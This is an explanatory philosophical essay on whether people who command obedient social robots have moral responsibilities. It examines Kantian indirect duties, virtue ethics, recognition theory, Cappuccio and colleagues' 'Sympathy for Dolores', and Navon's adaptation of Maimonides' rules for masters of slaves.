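# The responsibilities of a human who is master over a social robot

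## What it means to be a robot's master, and why it might matter

A social robot interacts with people through social behaviour, such as speech, gaze and displays of feeling. Researchers and companies have built social robots to keep elderly people company, teach children and help around the house. They design these robots to seem friendly and to follow orders. This combination raises the question of whether a person who has such a robot and gives it orders has moral responsibilities for how they treat it.

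Suppose a man lives with a robot that fetches things, reminds him of appointments and chats with him over dinner. He gives it orders all day, sometimes politely and sometimes rudely, and it always responds in the same cheerful voice. As far as anyone can tell, the robot feels nothing, so his rudeness does not hurt it. He may therefore owe nobody anything for how he treats it, or he may still owe something to the robot, to the people he lives among, or to himself.

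Cappuccio, Peeters and McDonald (2019) observe in *Sympathy for Dolores* that the human typically has the dominant role in a relationship with a social robot. The robot's looks and manner display loyalty and invite trust, and they prompt the owner, more or less openly, to act as its "master". This dominant role, or master role, is that of a user whom a robot obeys by design and treats as a superior. It depends on signs of deference as well as obedience. A dishwasher carries out instructions, but nobody feels like a master for switching it on. The master is often the robot's owner, but need not be. For example, a patient may give orders all day to a robot that belongs to the hospital.

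### Social robots in and around the home

In *Social Robots and Society*, Nyholm et al. (2023) give the usual definition of a robot as an embodied machine that takes in information about its surroundings through sensors and responds through actuators, such as motors, to carry out a task. A Roomba vacuum cleaner meets that definition but is not social. Paro, a robot shaped like a baby seal, is social without looking human, and some people find its responses to them soothing. NAO and Pepper are humanoids with stylised bodies, while Erica closely resembles a woman. Makers offer such robots for quite different roles. In August 2021, Elon Musk presented Tesla's humanoid as a worker that would take over factory jobs, whereas some sex robots are marketed as potential romantic companions. The voice assistants Alexa and Siri are not robots by this definition because they have no body, but their users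 also give orders to something that replies in speech.

Research on values in this field has dealt far more with care than with private ownership. Abbo, Belpaeme and Spitale (2025), in *Concerns and Values in Human-Robot Interactions*, searched four databases for work published from 2006 to 2023 on social robots in healthcare, education and private homes, and kept 43 publications. Of these, 24 dealt mainly with healthcare, five with education and one with the home. Only 25 of the 43 contained an empirical study, and the publications' authors worked in North America and Western Europe. So philosophers have argued about private masters more than researchers have closely studied actual ones. The review does list users who mistreat the robot as a concern, under the label "corruptor". It also includes the hope that a robot might act as a "mentor" and encourage virtuous conduct.

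People have a strong tendency to attribute human qualities to things that are not human, which psychologists call anthropomorphism. Nyholm et al. cite a 1944 experiment in which viewers found social meaning in the movements of geometric figures. Designers of social robots deliberately draw on this tendency by giving them faces, voices and gestures. Mois Navon, a scholar of Jewish philosophy, begins *The Virtuous Servant Owner* (2021) with what the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh calls the gap problem, in which users know by reason that the robot is a machine but experience it as more than a machine. Even a person who is quite sure that the robot is not conscious may feel sorry for it.

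### Automata and servitude

People linked self-moving machines with servitude long before robotics. In the first book of his *Politics*, from about 350 BCE, Aristotle divides the instruments of a craft into lifeless and living ones. A ship's pilot has a lifeless instrument in the rudder and a living one in the look-out man. Aristotle classes a slave as a living possession. He then imagines tools that do their own work, obeying or anticipating the will of others, like the legendary statues of Daedalus or the tripods of the god Hephaestus. If shuttles could weave and a plectrum could play the lyre by themselves, he writes, master craftsmen would not need servants, "nor masters slaves".

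Aristotle's remark explains why he thought a household needed slaves. He was not predicting automatons, and he went on to argue that some people are slaves by nature. But in his remark the automaton and the slave do the same work, and later writers kept the association. Nyholm et al. trace the word "robot" to Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, and from there to the Czech *robota*, roughly "forced labour". Navon cites the roboticist Hans Moravec, who wrote in 1988 that machines are by design our obedient and able slaves.

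In the same book of the *Politics*, Aristotle separates instruments of production, such as the shuttle, from instruments of action, such as a garment or a bed, which yield nothing beyond their use. He counts the slave as an instrument of action, because a slave mainly helps the master to live rather than making goods. A robot that fetches, reminds and keeps company also fits this category, much more than a welding arm does. Aristotle also says that abusing a master's authority injures both master and slave, because they share an interest as part and whole do. Nobody now accepts that account of slavery. The idea that misused mastery harms the master has lasted better, and it can hold even if a robot cannot be harmed.

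### Duties to a robot and duties regarding a robot

A moral patient is a being that others can wrong. A person is a moral patient, most people would say that a dog is one, and a stone is not. If a robot were a moral patient, its user could have duties to it. If it is not, the user may still have a duty to someone else, or to themselves, to treat the robot in certain ways. Philosophers call these duties regarding the robot, or indirect duties. For example, someone who borrows a neighbour's violin has a duty to the neighbour not to leave it out in the rain.

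Immanuel Kant applied the distinction to animals. In his lectures on ethics, which survive as notes by his students, he considered a man who has his dog shot because it can no longer earn a living for him. Kant held that the man breaches no duty to the dog, since the dog is incapable of judgement, but damages the kindly and humane qualities in himself, which he needs to fulfil his duties to mankind. Kant thought that a person who is cruel to animals has also hardened towards people.

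Kant gave the argument a firmer structure in the *Metaphysics of Morals*. As Korsgaard (2004) reconstructs it in *Fellow Creatures*, the argument begins with the claim that to have a duty to someone is to be morally constrained by their will. Only a being with a legislative will can constrain anyone like this, because it can govern itself by principles it has examined and lay them down for others. Animals act on principles but cannot step back and assess them, so they have no such will, and human beings can therefore have duties only to human beings. According to the passage that Michael Cholbi quotes in *A direct Kantian duty to animals*, the many people who think otherwise mistake a duty with regard to other beings for a duty to those beings.

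Kant gives his reason for treating animals well in the next section of the work (6:443). Violent and cruel treatment of animals dulls a person's shared feeling of their suffering, and so weakens a natural disposition that is very useful to morality in dealings with other people. He concludes that killing must be quick and painless and never for sport, that people must not work animals beyond their capacities, and that an old horse or dog has earned gratitude, as if it had been a member of the household. He extends a weaker version of this reasoning to lifeless things. Wantonly destroying what is beautiful in nature goes against a person's duty to himself, because it weakens a disposition to love something apart from its usefulness.

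The two texts differ somewhat on who is owed the duty. The lectures speak of indirect duties to humanity, while the *Metaphysics of Morals* says that even gratitude to the old dog, considered as a direct duty, is always a duty of the human being to himself. If the man with the robot owes good conduct only to other people, then a recluse who meets nobody might be free to treat his robot as he likes. But if he owes it to himself, he fails as soon as he lets his sympathy wither, whether or not anyone later suffers for it.

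Extending Kant's argument from dogs to robots requires another premise. A robot has no legislative will, so on his premises nobody has duties to it. But his case against cruelty to animals depends on sympathy for their suffering, and a robot that feels nothing does not suffer. One could therefore class it with lifeless things, where Kant's demands are slighter. Navon argues that it belongs nearer to the animals, because users attribute mental states to it and become emotionally engaged with it much as they do with a living creature. This claim about users could turn out to be false. If a whimpering robot arouses the same pity as a whimpering dog, learning to ignore the robot may blunt pity for the dog, but if people easily keep the two apart, Kant's argument has much less force for robots.

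In another respect, the indirect account suits robots better than dogs. Many readers think that a man who shoots his faithful dog wrongs the dog, not only himself or other people, and Korsgaard argues that Kant's own premises, properly followed, ground obligations to animals. This objection does not apply to a robot that has no experiences, because such a robot cannot be a victim.

Some philosophers reject this starting point. Navon distinguishes an "insides count" camp, which holds that moral standing depends on whether a being is conscious or can feel, from an "appearances" camp, which includes Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel. The second camp points out that nobody has direct access to another mind, human or otherwise, and that people in fact decide how to treat others based on how those others behave and the relationships they form with them. On this view, a social robot might deserve some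 moral consideration in its own right. Cappuccio and colleagues use the terms differently. They want to credit robots with the status of moral patients, but they deny that robots have rights, and their case does not depend on mistreatment being bad for the robot. In the stricter sense defined above, they defend duties regarding robots. They also see no scientific reason to believe that even the most complex service robots of their day were minimally sentient.

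### Virtue, vice and habit

Kant is describing virtues when he talks of kindly and humane qualities. A virtue is a settled good disposition to feel, judge and act, and a vice is a settled bad one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* (2003), revised in May 2026, contrasts a virtue with a habit such as being a tea-drinker. Being a tea-drinker implies little else about a person, whereas an honest person notices and dislikes dishonesty, chooses honest friends, brings up her children to be honest, and treats the fact that something would be a lie as a strong reason not to say it.

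One outburst at a robot, or even several, is weak evidence of a master's character unless we know the reasons. An engineer who kicks a robot to test its balance is not being cruel. Good manners towards a robot may not reflect virtue either, since a master may say "please" only because guests are listening.

Habits matter because people form their characters through them. Aristotle says in *The Nicomachean Ethics* that people acquire moral virtue by habit rather than by nature, and he derives the Greek word for "moral" from the word for habit. On this view, giving a robot thousands of orders a year might shape its master's character. Kant's account is less similar to Aristotle's than it looks. Korsgaard notes that Kant did not have Aristotelian habituation in mind. He thought that a person could cultivate certain feelings, such as sympathy, and that these feelings then assist morality from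 outside, as a taste for exercise assists health. Aristotle instead considered feeling rightly to be part of being good.

Virtue also requires practical wisdom, Aristotle's *phronesis*, which is the ability to see what matters most in a situation and what it calls for. This ability comes with experience. Well-meaning children lack it, which is why they so often harm the people they intend to help. A wise owner of a robot sees that the machine has no feelings to hurt, and might conclude that she doesn't need to be polite to it. But she may also see that a four-year-old is watching and learning from her how to speak to those who serve, which seems to be a reason for politeness.

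### How treatment could matter if the robot feels nothing

Bad treatment of an unfeeling robot might matter, first, because it forms habits. Someone who barks at a compliant humanoid every day may come to enjoy it or stop noticing it. The carry-over claim is that such habits also spread to how he later treats people or animals. Kant told his students that English law kept butchers off juries because their trade was supposed to habituate them to death. That shows people believed something similar about butchers, but it is hardly evidence that they were right. Many people swear at their computers for decades without swearing at their colleagues, so a habit of mistreating robots might not spread either. Whether it does is a matter for experiment, and Cappuccio and colleagues conceded in 2019 that systematic long-term studies with robots were still lacking.

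The way a person treats a robot might also show what that person is already like. In *Virtue and Vice in our relationship with robots*, Robert Sparrow argues that someone's cruelty to a robot may reveal something about his character that gives others reason to criticise him, even if it has no implications for his future behaviour towards people or animals. A study that found no carry-over would therefore not refute this expressive claim. Sparrow acknowledges that he is ready to condemn viciousness towards robots but sees no reason to praise kindness towards them, an odd asymmetry that he needs to explain.

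Finally, a person who mistreats a robot may set an example. Cappuccio and colleagues say that the abuser offers others conduct to imitate, and they worry especially about the young, whose bad tendencies may become deeply ingrained if role models are poor or absent. This is a reason against mistreatment only when somebody is watching or will hear of it, but it does not depend on the master's own character. An adult who speaks harshly to a robot, knowing it is a machine, and who would never speak to a waiter that way, may still teach a child that this is how to talk to a servant.

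### Four answers

Philosophers have drawn at least four conclusions about the master's position. Cappuccio and colleagues hold that the dominant role should itself bring responsibilities, because living with an obedient robot gives its user opportunities to become a better or worse person. Navon would keep the robot as a servant and have its owner treat it with the courtesy due to one, a model he takes from the medieval Jewish thinker Maimonides. Joanna Bryson, in a 2010 article titled "Robots Should Be Slaves", regards a robot as a tool whose owner has duties only to people. Others, including Miller, object to mastery itself. In a passage Navon quotes, Miller argues that people harm their own moral character by setting themselves up as masters, even over machines.

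## The view that the dominant role brings responsibilities

Cappuccio and colleagues say in a single sentence that the human's dominant role over a social robot "should be loaded with various responsibilities". Most of their argument concerns how the role could damage the character of the person who holds it. They say much less about how this danger would create a responsibility.

### Moral consideration without rights

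Some defenders of robot rights would base them on a quality such as sentience or free will. Cappuccio and colleagues reply that existing robots lack self-awareness, motivations, preferences and the other qualities likely to count, and that nobody has the tools to predict when robots will acquire them. Other defenders hold that societies create rights through their practices, and point out that some places already give legal rights to animals, corporations and parts of the natural world. On this view, a robot might gain rights by playing a part in social life.

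The authors find the social argument more promising, but they think it supports something weaker than rights. People can have emotionally intense dealings with a robot without granting it a status or dignity comparable to their own. The authors borrow a test from Robert Sparrow, who asks whether anyone would put the preservation of a robot ahead of the rights of a human being, and they say that robots cannot pass it in our society. They add that people regard robots as tools, and that a mere tool cannot hold rights. This reason is weak by itself, because slave-owning societies also regarded slaves as tools, and that did not weaken the slaves' claims. Robots differ from slaves in having no mind, and the case against robot rights depends on that difference.

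However, rights are only one form of moral consideration. The authors describe habitual cruelty to a robot as self-harm because it keeps the user from developing his moral nature. They call robots worthy of moral consideration because of this harm to the user.

They argue that it makes little difference that the user knows the robot is a machine. People form many habits of feeling and response without reflection, and a lifelike robot triggers many of the same responses as a person. They cite a 2015 experiment in which Suzuki and colleagues recorded the brain's electrical activity to measure empathy for pain in human and robot hands. But a brief, automatic feeling of empathy is very different from a change of character.

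### Recognition and pseudo-recognition

Virtue ethics alone does not explain why a robot should affect its user's character more than a car does, so the view also draws on recognition theory, which studies how people recognise one another as persons with a certain standing. *Analyzing Recognition* (Ikäheimo and Laitinen, 2009) distinguishes recognising persons from identifying and acknowledging. A guard who checks a prisoner's number identifies him correctly, but may grant him no standing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recognition* explains that to recognise someone, for example as an autonomous agent, is also to value her for it, and often to have obligations to treat her accordingly.

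Most theorists of recognition think that people depend on feedback from others to form a stable sense of who they are, and that persistent demeaning treatment makes it harder for them to value themselves and their projects. Axel Honneth, a leading theorist, holds that people gain self-confidence from loving relationships, self-respect from having legal rights, and self-esteem from society's recognition of their accomplishments. *Recognition in interaction* (2023) similarly divides recognition into love or care, respect, and esteem, with respect concerning people simply as persons.

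A robot's deference looks more like the older idea of honour, which people once received as members of a group in a social hierarchy, than like respect or esteem in Honneth's sense. Respect is for equals and esteem is for achievements, whereas the robot treats its user as a superior even if the user has achieved nothing. A robot may also imitate affection, but its user feels like a master because it imitates deference to someone of higher rank.

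Since the robot has no mind, it can give only pseudo-recognition, an imitation of recognition. In *Robots and Human Sociality* (2016), Arto Laitinen describes feedback from robots as a combination of objective, non-social feedback and a kind of simulated recognition. For example, a robot that tells its owner he has walked 8,000 steps reports a fact, but if it adds that it is proud of him, it imitates esteem. Laitinen thinks that to interact with robots, people need to interpret them as if they had beliefs and aims, but that treating them fully as persons would be a category mistake. He also thinks that the rewarding experiences people get from robots need not be deceptive.

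### How deference could become a habit of command

The mechanism begins when a user feels that the robot recognises him. It looks at him, picks up his mood and responds in a suitable tone, so it seems to be a person who sees him as a person too. Cappuccio and colleagues argue that people learn from such recognition which of their character traits to reinforce, and that it also builds their self-esteem and helps them identify with social roles, such as father, husband or employee. Among people, identifying with a role usually leads a person to acknowledge some public responsibilities.

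The robot also reinforces its user's superior position by deferring to him as well as obeying him. People see themselves partly through what others expect of them, so a user whose companion treats him as a master all day may come to see himself as one.

Any human can be master over a social robot, however unprepared or unworthy. Authority over other people, by contrast, usually comes with wisdom, expertise, moral responsibility and public accountability, or at least people expect it to. A hospital consultant gives orders to junior doctors, but she had to qualify first and can lose her post if she behaves badly.

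A robot that follows orders blindly also does not judge or question its user, and its makers may program it to ignore rudeness. People who serve others can resign, complain or look hurt, and an employer may realize from even a small sign of resentment that he has gone too far. The user of such a robot receives recognition without having to give any in return.

The authors expect a user who has complete control over something that seems intelligent and autonomous to develop a sense of entitlement. He will gradually stop feeling responsible for how he uses that control. With repetition, he will become authoritarian and expect others to serve and cherish him, without ever feeling challenged by them or responsible for them. The authors connect this to what philosopher of technology Shannon Vallor calls moral deskilling. They fear that the user's empathy will weaken and, in the worst case, that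 he will tolerate or repeat abuse against living creatures. They think insecure people who constantly seek confirmation from others are most at risk.

The argument relies on a description of how recognition typically works and on press articles from 2016 to 2018, rather than on long-term studies. The articles show that people worry that commanding Alexa and Siri makes children lazy and spoiled, but not that the worry is justified. The mechanism also has five steps, each of which could fail. A user must feel that the robot recognises him, take this as confirmation of his rank, come to feel entitled, form a lasting habit, and carry the habit into his dealings with people. If 70% of the users who reached each step completed it, only about 17% would complete all five. The 70% is invented, but the calculation shows why a plausible story with many steps may describe only a minority of users. That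 minority could still be a lot of people if robots became as common as telephones.

### Why a robot servant might corrupt more than a human one

Cappuccio and colleagues suggest that robot servants might corrupt their masters' character even more than human slaves would, though they do not claim that owning a robot is as bad as owning a person. They argue that a master of human slaves should feel at least indirectly questioned by them, because the slaves have their own view of him and he may know that they resent him. A master of robots knows from the beginning that his servants feel nothing. Cappuccio and colleagues think this knowledge relieves him of responsibility, empathy and care but leaves his desire to dominate as strong as before.

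This argument is hard to reconcile with their claim that knowing the robot is a machine makes little difference to the habits its user forms. If that knowledge can remove the user's sense of responsibility, it might also spoil his pleasure in being master. It is hard to feel important when a machine calls you "sir" because you chose that in the settings. Beliefs may weaken restraint more easily than they weaken desire, but a reply along those lines would need evidence.

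History also gives some reason to doubt the comparison. Many slave owners do not seem to have felt questioned by their slaves, or they suppressed the feeling with theories about natural inferiority. Human slavery trained masters to ignore real suffering. Owning a robot that feels nothing cannot do this, so although a robot's master lacks one source of restraint, he has less cruelty to get used to.

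### Coeckelbergh's objections

In 2010, before *Sympathy for Dolores* appeared, Mark Coeckelbergh raised objections to basing moral consideration for robots on virtue ethics. One, the application problem, is that virtue ethics does not specify which things call for virtuous treatment or what that treatment involves. It may be compassionate to be gentle with a robot dog, but this does not tell us whether to be gentle with a washing machine. Another, the justification problem, is that it gives no reason for including some things and leaving out others.

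Cappuccio and colleagues answer both objections with recognition theory. They argue that social robots call for moral consideration because users recognise them as social agents and they appear to recognise users in return. People do not have this sort of relationship with cars, weapons or industrial robots, however complex those machines are. This gives a usable criterion that explains why people might worry about a child who screams at a talking robot but not about one who screams at a toaster.

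The criterion is a matter of degree, because many toys, game characters and voice assistants also seem to recognise the people who use them. It also depends on the user. According to the paper, abusing robots would not lead to vicious traits if people did not see the robots as having feelings and goals. The paper does not blame a worker who dismantles old robots, or kicks new ones to test their stability, for refusing to empathise with them, because he has never had a social relationship with them. But a cold-hearted owner who has never felt anything for his robot might then have fewer responsibilities than an affectionate one. This is strange if the responsibilities come from being the robot's master, since both owners hold that role.

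Coeckelbergh also objected that the argument is only indirect. Under it, considerate treatment of robots matters because of its effect on human beings, but he thought that moral concern should be based at least partly on the one who receives it. He suspected that a person might develop enough compassion by being kind to a single pet robot, and would then have no reason to care about any others. He also argued that virtue ethicists would have to appeal to human nature to explain why humans have a special place, and would therefore return to ranking beings by their properties.

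Coeckelbergh and Gunkel (2026) take the criticism further in *A Relational Approach to Moral Standing*. They argue that people first decide who counts morally and only then "find" the essential properties that seem to justify the decision. On their view, moral status results from social interaction, and virtue ethics makes the same mistake as its rivals by deriving how people ought to treat a being from what that being is.

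Cappuccio and colleagues reply that their own version does not rank beings by their properties. They judge the quality of the relationship between user and robot, and they see virtue as living responsibly and harmoniously with everything in one's environment, natural or artificial. This answers the charge about ranking, but the argument is still indirect, because on their account damage to the human is what makes a relationship with a robot go badly. That is a weakness only if the robot could be a victim too.

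### One-sided recognition and practical wisdom

Another objection comes from within recognition theory. Recognition between people is mutual, but a robot only simulates recognising a person. Ikäheimo, in *Analysing Social Inclusion in Terms of Recognitive Attitudes*, identifies a sense of "recognition" that applies only to persons, while others say that people can also recognise the value of animals or even of inanimate nature. This wider sense might allow a user to recognise a robot, but it would not let the robot recognise the user. Visala, in *Philosophical and Cognitive Perspectives on Recognition and Persons*, explains that recognising someone requires complex mental processing that combines emotional and social cognition.

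Cappuccio and colleagues accept that recognition by a robot is one-sided, but reply that this does not protect the user. Even though the robot's responses are simulated, the user's feelings are real, and repeating them can strengthen his dispositions. For this to happen, he only needs to take an authoritarian stance and find the sense of entitlement rewarding. This seems right about how habits form, since a boxer improves his punch by hitting a bag that isn't fighting him.

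Hegel's account of master and slave suggests a harder version of the objection. In the *Phenomenology of Spirit* (1807), two people fight for recognition until one submits and becomes the other's slave. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the winner is still not satisfied, because he wanted recognition from a free and competent judge and no longer sees the slave as one. A robot is an even worse judge than the slave, because it has no opinion of its master. If Hegel is right, a robot's deference should leave its user unsatisfied, and the mechanism might stop before he comes to feel entitled. But an unsatisfied user could also keep demanding signs of deference, as vain people often do with flatterers they despise. We can't tell from the theory alone which reaction is more common.

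The authors also consider an objection from practical wisdom. Telling a robot from a human takes very little wisdom, so a wise user should see that only relationships with people matter morally. The authors answer that this objection treats practical wisdom as more intellectual than it is. Character combines deliberate judgement with habits that a person cannot directly inspect or control, and practical wisdom depends partly on well-trained feelings. A user may therefore know all the relevant facts and still pick up a bad habit. The authors are also wary of advising people to suppress their empathy for robots. Their answer explains why knowledge may fail to protect a user, but does not show that knowledge usually fails.

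The philosopher Gilbert Harman poses a more radical challenge. He used psychological experiments to argue that situations affect conduct more than character does, and that character traits may not exist. If he is right, a man might be a tyrant to his robot at home and considerate in the office because the situations are different. Cappuccio and colleagues reply that Harman looks only at outward behaviour and overlooks Aristotle's distinction between a virtuous person and one who has to struggle to control bad desires. They claim only that people can develop relatively stable, "locally consistent" dispositions. This position is reasonable, but it weakens their warning about society, because a man with locally consistent dispositions may be a tyrant only towards his robot.

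### The anthropomorphizing while dehumanizing paradox

Cappuccio and colleagues think the trouble lies in how social robots are designed and sold, as well as in how individual users behave. Makers design the robots to look, behave and express emotion like people, which encourages users to become attached to them. Companies then sell the robots as commodities, and buyers use them as mere means to their own ends. Cappuccio and colleagues call this the "anthropomorphizing while dehumanizing robots paradox". They take up Sparrow's point that makers design robots to be like humans and also to be owned by humans and obey them. They argue that robots will seem more and more like slaves as they become more autonomous, because slavery is by definition owning an intelligent and autonomous agent and using it as an instrument.

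This is probably a tension rather than a strict paradox. A person can believe that a robot is a tool and still feel attached to it without contradiction, just as a violinist may love an instrument she bought and uses every day. The paper describes the conflict as mainly emotional, since the user responds to the robot as a companion but is expected to treat it as a thing. It suggests that living with this conflict may encourage egocentric and narcissistic traits.

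One of the two remedies they consider is to design robots that are less humanlike and do less to invite empathy and attachment. This would remove half of the tension, but they object that a robot often needs a companionable manner to win the trust and cooperation of a child, an elderly person or a patient with disabilities. The objection is strong for those robots and much weaker for a household robot that only fetches and cleans, which could probably do its job without displaying loyalty to anyone.

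Alternatively, users could learn to feel more care and respect for their robots. The paper raises the concern that people would then become too attached to dispose of a robot when it was no longer useful. If companies also go on selling robots as disposable goods, a user who cares more about his robot may feel the conflict more sharply. The paper concludes that people need a new concept of recognition that allows for both use and care, and leaves others to develop it.

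Cappuccio and colleagues think that encouraging a user to treat a robot with care and respect might sometimes make the user's condition worse. This is a difficulty for their own view of the dominant role, because if a master has responsibilities, the obvious one is to treat the robot this way.

### From the role to the responsibilities

If the mechanism works exactly as described, being a robot's master is risky for a person's character, but that alone does not give the master any duties. Fame and sudden wealth also tend to corrupt people, yet a lottery winner does not acquire special responsibilities by winning. The risk might instead be a reason to avoid the role altogether, or a reason for companies to make less deferential robots.

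The claim that the role "should be loaded" with responsibilities is also ambiguous. It may mean that every master already has them, or that society ought to attach them to a role that currently lacks them. The rest of the passage fits the second meaning better, because the complaint there is that robots give people a master's power without the responsibility and accountability that usually go with authority. In that case the paper is proposing a reform, and a master could reasonably ask what obliges him before anyone has adopted it. The paper also expresses doubt that any general rule could settle in advance which actions towards robots are vicious, so it does not list the responsibilities.

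Recognition theory alone cannot establish the master's duties. The philosopher Robert Brandom holds that recognising someone means regarding her as having commitments and entitlements, and as capable of responsibility and authority. A housekeeper who recognises a man as her employer accepts that he may give her instructions, but she also expects him to pay her and speak to her decently. A robot imitates this acceptance but usually makes no such demands, and even if it did complain, it would have no real claim. So if its master has responsibilities, they must come from what he owes to himself or to other people, or from some norm that applies to power in general.

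Kant described a duty to oneself not to let one's character decay. A similar duty would fit the paper's account of mistreatment as self-harm. It might require a master to notice how he speaks to his robot, to spend time with people who contradict him, and to change the robot's settings if he finds he enjoys its submission too much. But it would not require courtesy from someone whose character is unaffected by how he treats machines. It would also apply to a man surrounded by flattering friends, so it is not a special duty of masters.

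Some people doubt that duties to oneself make sense. You can release a friend from a debt he owes you, so it seems that someone who owes a duty to himself could release himself whenever he liked, and the duty would hardly bind him. A defender of these duties has to say that a person cannot release himself from some of them. A virtue ethicist could avoid the dispute by saying that a good person would take care of his character, whether or not we call this a duty. That would support the paper's advice, but it would give "responsibilities" a weaker meaning than most readers expect.

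**Duties to other people.** If giving orders to a robot makes a man more likely to bully his partner, children or staff, he wrongs them by ignoring that risk. A drunk driver likewise wrongs others by exposing them to danger, even if he gets home without an accident. This premise explains to whom the master owes his responsibility and why others may criticise him. But it requires evidence that the way people treat robots affects the way they treat other people, and a slight increase in impatience would not justify the same demands as a serious increase in violence. The duty would also fall on anyone else whose treatment of robots had this effect, such as a visitor.

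Some duties to others may not depend on carry-over. According to the review *Sven Nyholm, Humans and Robots*, Nyholm argues that people should treat robots that look like humans or animals with some restraint, out of respect for human beings or other beings with moral status. For example, a man who beats a robot made to look like a woman might show disrespect to women even if he never harms one. On this view, a single act could be wrong even if it never becomes a habit. However, the duty depends on what the robot looks like, not on who is in charge of it, so it would apply to a stranger who attacks a humanoid in the street but would hardly apply to an owner who is rude to a deferential voice in a plastic box.

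The view that the dominant role should carry responsibilities "as such" needs a premise about the role itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, citing the philosopher Michael Hardimon's 1994 work, notes that people in intimate relationships often have duties defined by cultural expectations about their roles. A father, for instance, owes his child things that a neighbour does not. Perhaps a person who becomes a robot's master also takes on duties with the role.

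But there are few settled expectations of robot masters so far. Even if a society developed some, they would not be binding without a further reason to meet them. Slave-owning societies had ideas about how a good master should behave, but living up to them did not make anyone's mastery legitimate.

The power of parents and guardians comes with duties of care largely because children depend on them and suffer if neglected. A robot depends on its owner to charge it, but it does not suffer when he forgets. His power over the robot therefore gives him no duty to look after it for its own sake, but it does give him duties to people who depend on him through the robot. If a woman controls the robot that lifts her disabled father out of bed, she also has power over her father, and she must not leave him waiting because she is angry with him.

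In familiar cases, the demand for accountability usually comes from people whom power affects. A driver, for example, needs a licence because a car can kill someone. Suppose, then, that all power should come with accountability, whoever or whatever is subject to it. If a robot's master affects only himself and the people around him, this premise leads back to duties to himself and to them. His role can make those duties more pressing without creating a new kind of duty, because he gives orders every day and has far more opportunity than a visitor to form a bad habit. In the same way, a man who drinks too much has more reason to be careful if he keeps a wine cellar.

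## The view that owners should treat robots as a good master treats a servant

Cappuccio and colleagues do not list the responsibilities they think a master should have. Navon does in *The Virtuous Servant Owner*, drawing mainly on the rules that Maimonides, a twelfth-century philosopher and jurist, wrote for masters of slaves. Navon says that nobody could justify owning a person today, however kind the owner, and he wants to apply the rules only to robots.

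His article covers only "mindless humanoids", robots that look and behave somewhat like people but have no consciousness, not even the feelings of an animal. In *The Moral Status of Artificial Intelligence*, Navon (2023) extends the same advice to programs such as ChatGPT, Siri and Alexa, because people also respond to them as if they were human. He does not extend it to conscious machines. He argues that programming a conscious robot to serve would stop it from pursuing its own highest good and make its life meaningless. He also reads a Talmudic story about an artificial man as forbidding people to create conscious robots for any purpose. So he would object to enslaving a conscious robot even if its master were kind.

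### Virtue against authenticity

Navon thinks that a robot's owner faces a dilemma. If the owner treats a humanlike robot coldly, as a machine, he has to suppress his natural empathy, and he may get used to treating people as objects too. If he treats it warmly, he may start to think of it as a friend. He may then neglect people because robots are easier to deal with, or give a machine money and attention that a person needs. Navon calls this conflict the Virtue-Authenticity Dialectic. He uses "authenticity" to mean the value of relationships in which both sides understand what they are thinking, saying and doing.

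Suppose a widow talks to her robot every evening and gradually stops ringing her sister, because the robot never brings up old quarrels. She is gentle with the robot, but it doesn't know her, and she is giving up a sister who does. Navon thinks that virtue ethicists who write about robots, including Cappuccio and colleagues, protect owners from becoming cruel but not from withdrawing from other people as the widow does. Both dangers are predictions about how people will behave, and for evidence Navon relies on other writers, such as Sherry Turkle, who studies how people relate to technology.

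### Maimonides' rules for masters

The rule that Navon uses closes the Laws of Slaves in Maimonides' legal code. It is usually numbered 9:8, as in Sefaria's online edition (*Mishneh Torah, Slaves.9.8*), although Navon's article gives 8:9. It concerns "Canaanite" slaves, which in this code means non-Jewish slaves. The law let a master make such a slave work and refuse to feed him, leaving him to beg from door to door. Maimonides explains that courts do not step in to protect an adult's property, and that a master will look after his own money, since unfed slaves run away or die. A robot's owner has the same sort of reason to charge it. The law also forbade masters to free these slaves, except for purposes such as making up the ten men needed for synagogue prayer.

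The law let masters work non-Israelite slaves relentlessly. According to *The Treatment of Non-Israelite Slaves* (Diamond, 2016), Maimonides defined relentless work as work with no set limit or no useful purpose.

Maimonides first states what the law permits, then writes that piety and wisdom call for more. A master should be merciful and just, and should not overburden the slave or distress him. He should give the slave every kind of food and drink. The early sages shared each dish with their slaves, and fed their animals and slaves before they sat down to eat. A master should not humiliate a slave by hand or by word, because the Torah gave slaves over to service and not to shame. He should speak gently to the slave and listen to his complaints, rather than keep shouting at him in anger.

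Maimonides gives several reasons why masters should be merciful to their slaves. Slaves look to their master's hand as people look to God, so the master knows what it is to depend on someone's favour. Job, who did not deny his servants justice when they quarrelled with him, said that the same God had formed him and them in the womb. Maimonides also says that the descendants of Abraham are merciful to everyone, and he associates cruelty with idolaters. God's mercy extends to all his works, and he commands people to imitate him. He will also be merciful to those who show mercy.

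Scholars disagree about how binding the rule is. In Navon's translation, piety and wisdom "demand" this conduct, while the translation on Sefaria only describes what piety and wisdom are. Diamond calls the rule a "codified recommendation", but Navon argues in his thesis that Maimonides made kindness an obligation by placing it in a legal code. If Diamond is right, a master who did only what the law requires would lack piety but would breach no duty. Navon's model would then give a robot's owner an ideal rather than a responsibility.

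### What carries over to a robot

The rules Navon keeps from Maimonides are largely a code of manners. He drops the rules about food. He turns the ban on humiliation into a rule against hitting robots or raising one's voice at them in anger, and the rule about gentle speech into a reason to say "please" and "thank you". He also keeps the rule about listening to complaints, so somebody must first program the robot to complain. He offers no counterpart to the rule against a heavy yoke, although it comes early in Maimonides' list and probably mattered a great deal to servants. A robot does not get tired from cleaning floors all night, and pointless work does not insult it.

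Maimonides' reasons for treating a slave well are harder to apply to robots than the conduct he recommends. In his thesis, Navon sorts these reasons using Kierkegaard's stages of life. Some are based on the slave's likeness to his master, some on God's command, and some on the master's own interest. Navon says that likeness gives no reason to be kind to a robot, because it was not formed in a womb and is never hungry. An owner who is courteous to it because of its "humanity" is making a mistake, and he owes the robot itself no more than he owes a toaster. But Navon thinks that God's command and self-interest still apply, because they concern the master's character, whatever the servant is.

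On this account, a believer has a duty to God, and perhaps also to himself, to treat the robot well. Navon presents his model as usable by people of any background, but a reader who does not share his faith is left with the claim that mercy improves the merciful person's character. That claim is close to Kant's about animals, and it needs the same evidence about what people learn from how they treat robots.

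Navon infers from Maimonides' wording that the nature of the recipient of mercy does not matter. The psalm that Maimonides quotes extends God's mercy to all his "works", a word that might cover machines as well as creatures. The Talmud promises mercy to anyone who is merciful "to the creations", but Maimonides leaves out those last three words. This evidence is weak because Maimonides was writing about slaves and had no need to say who should receive the mercy.

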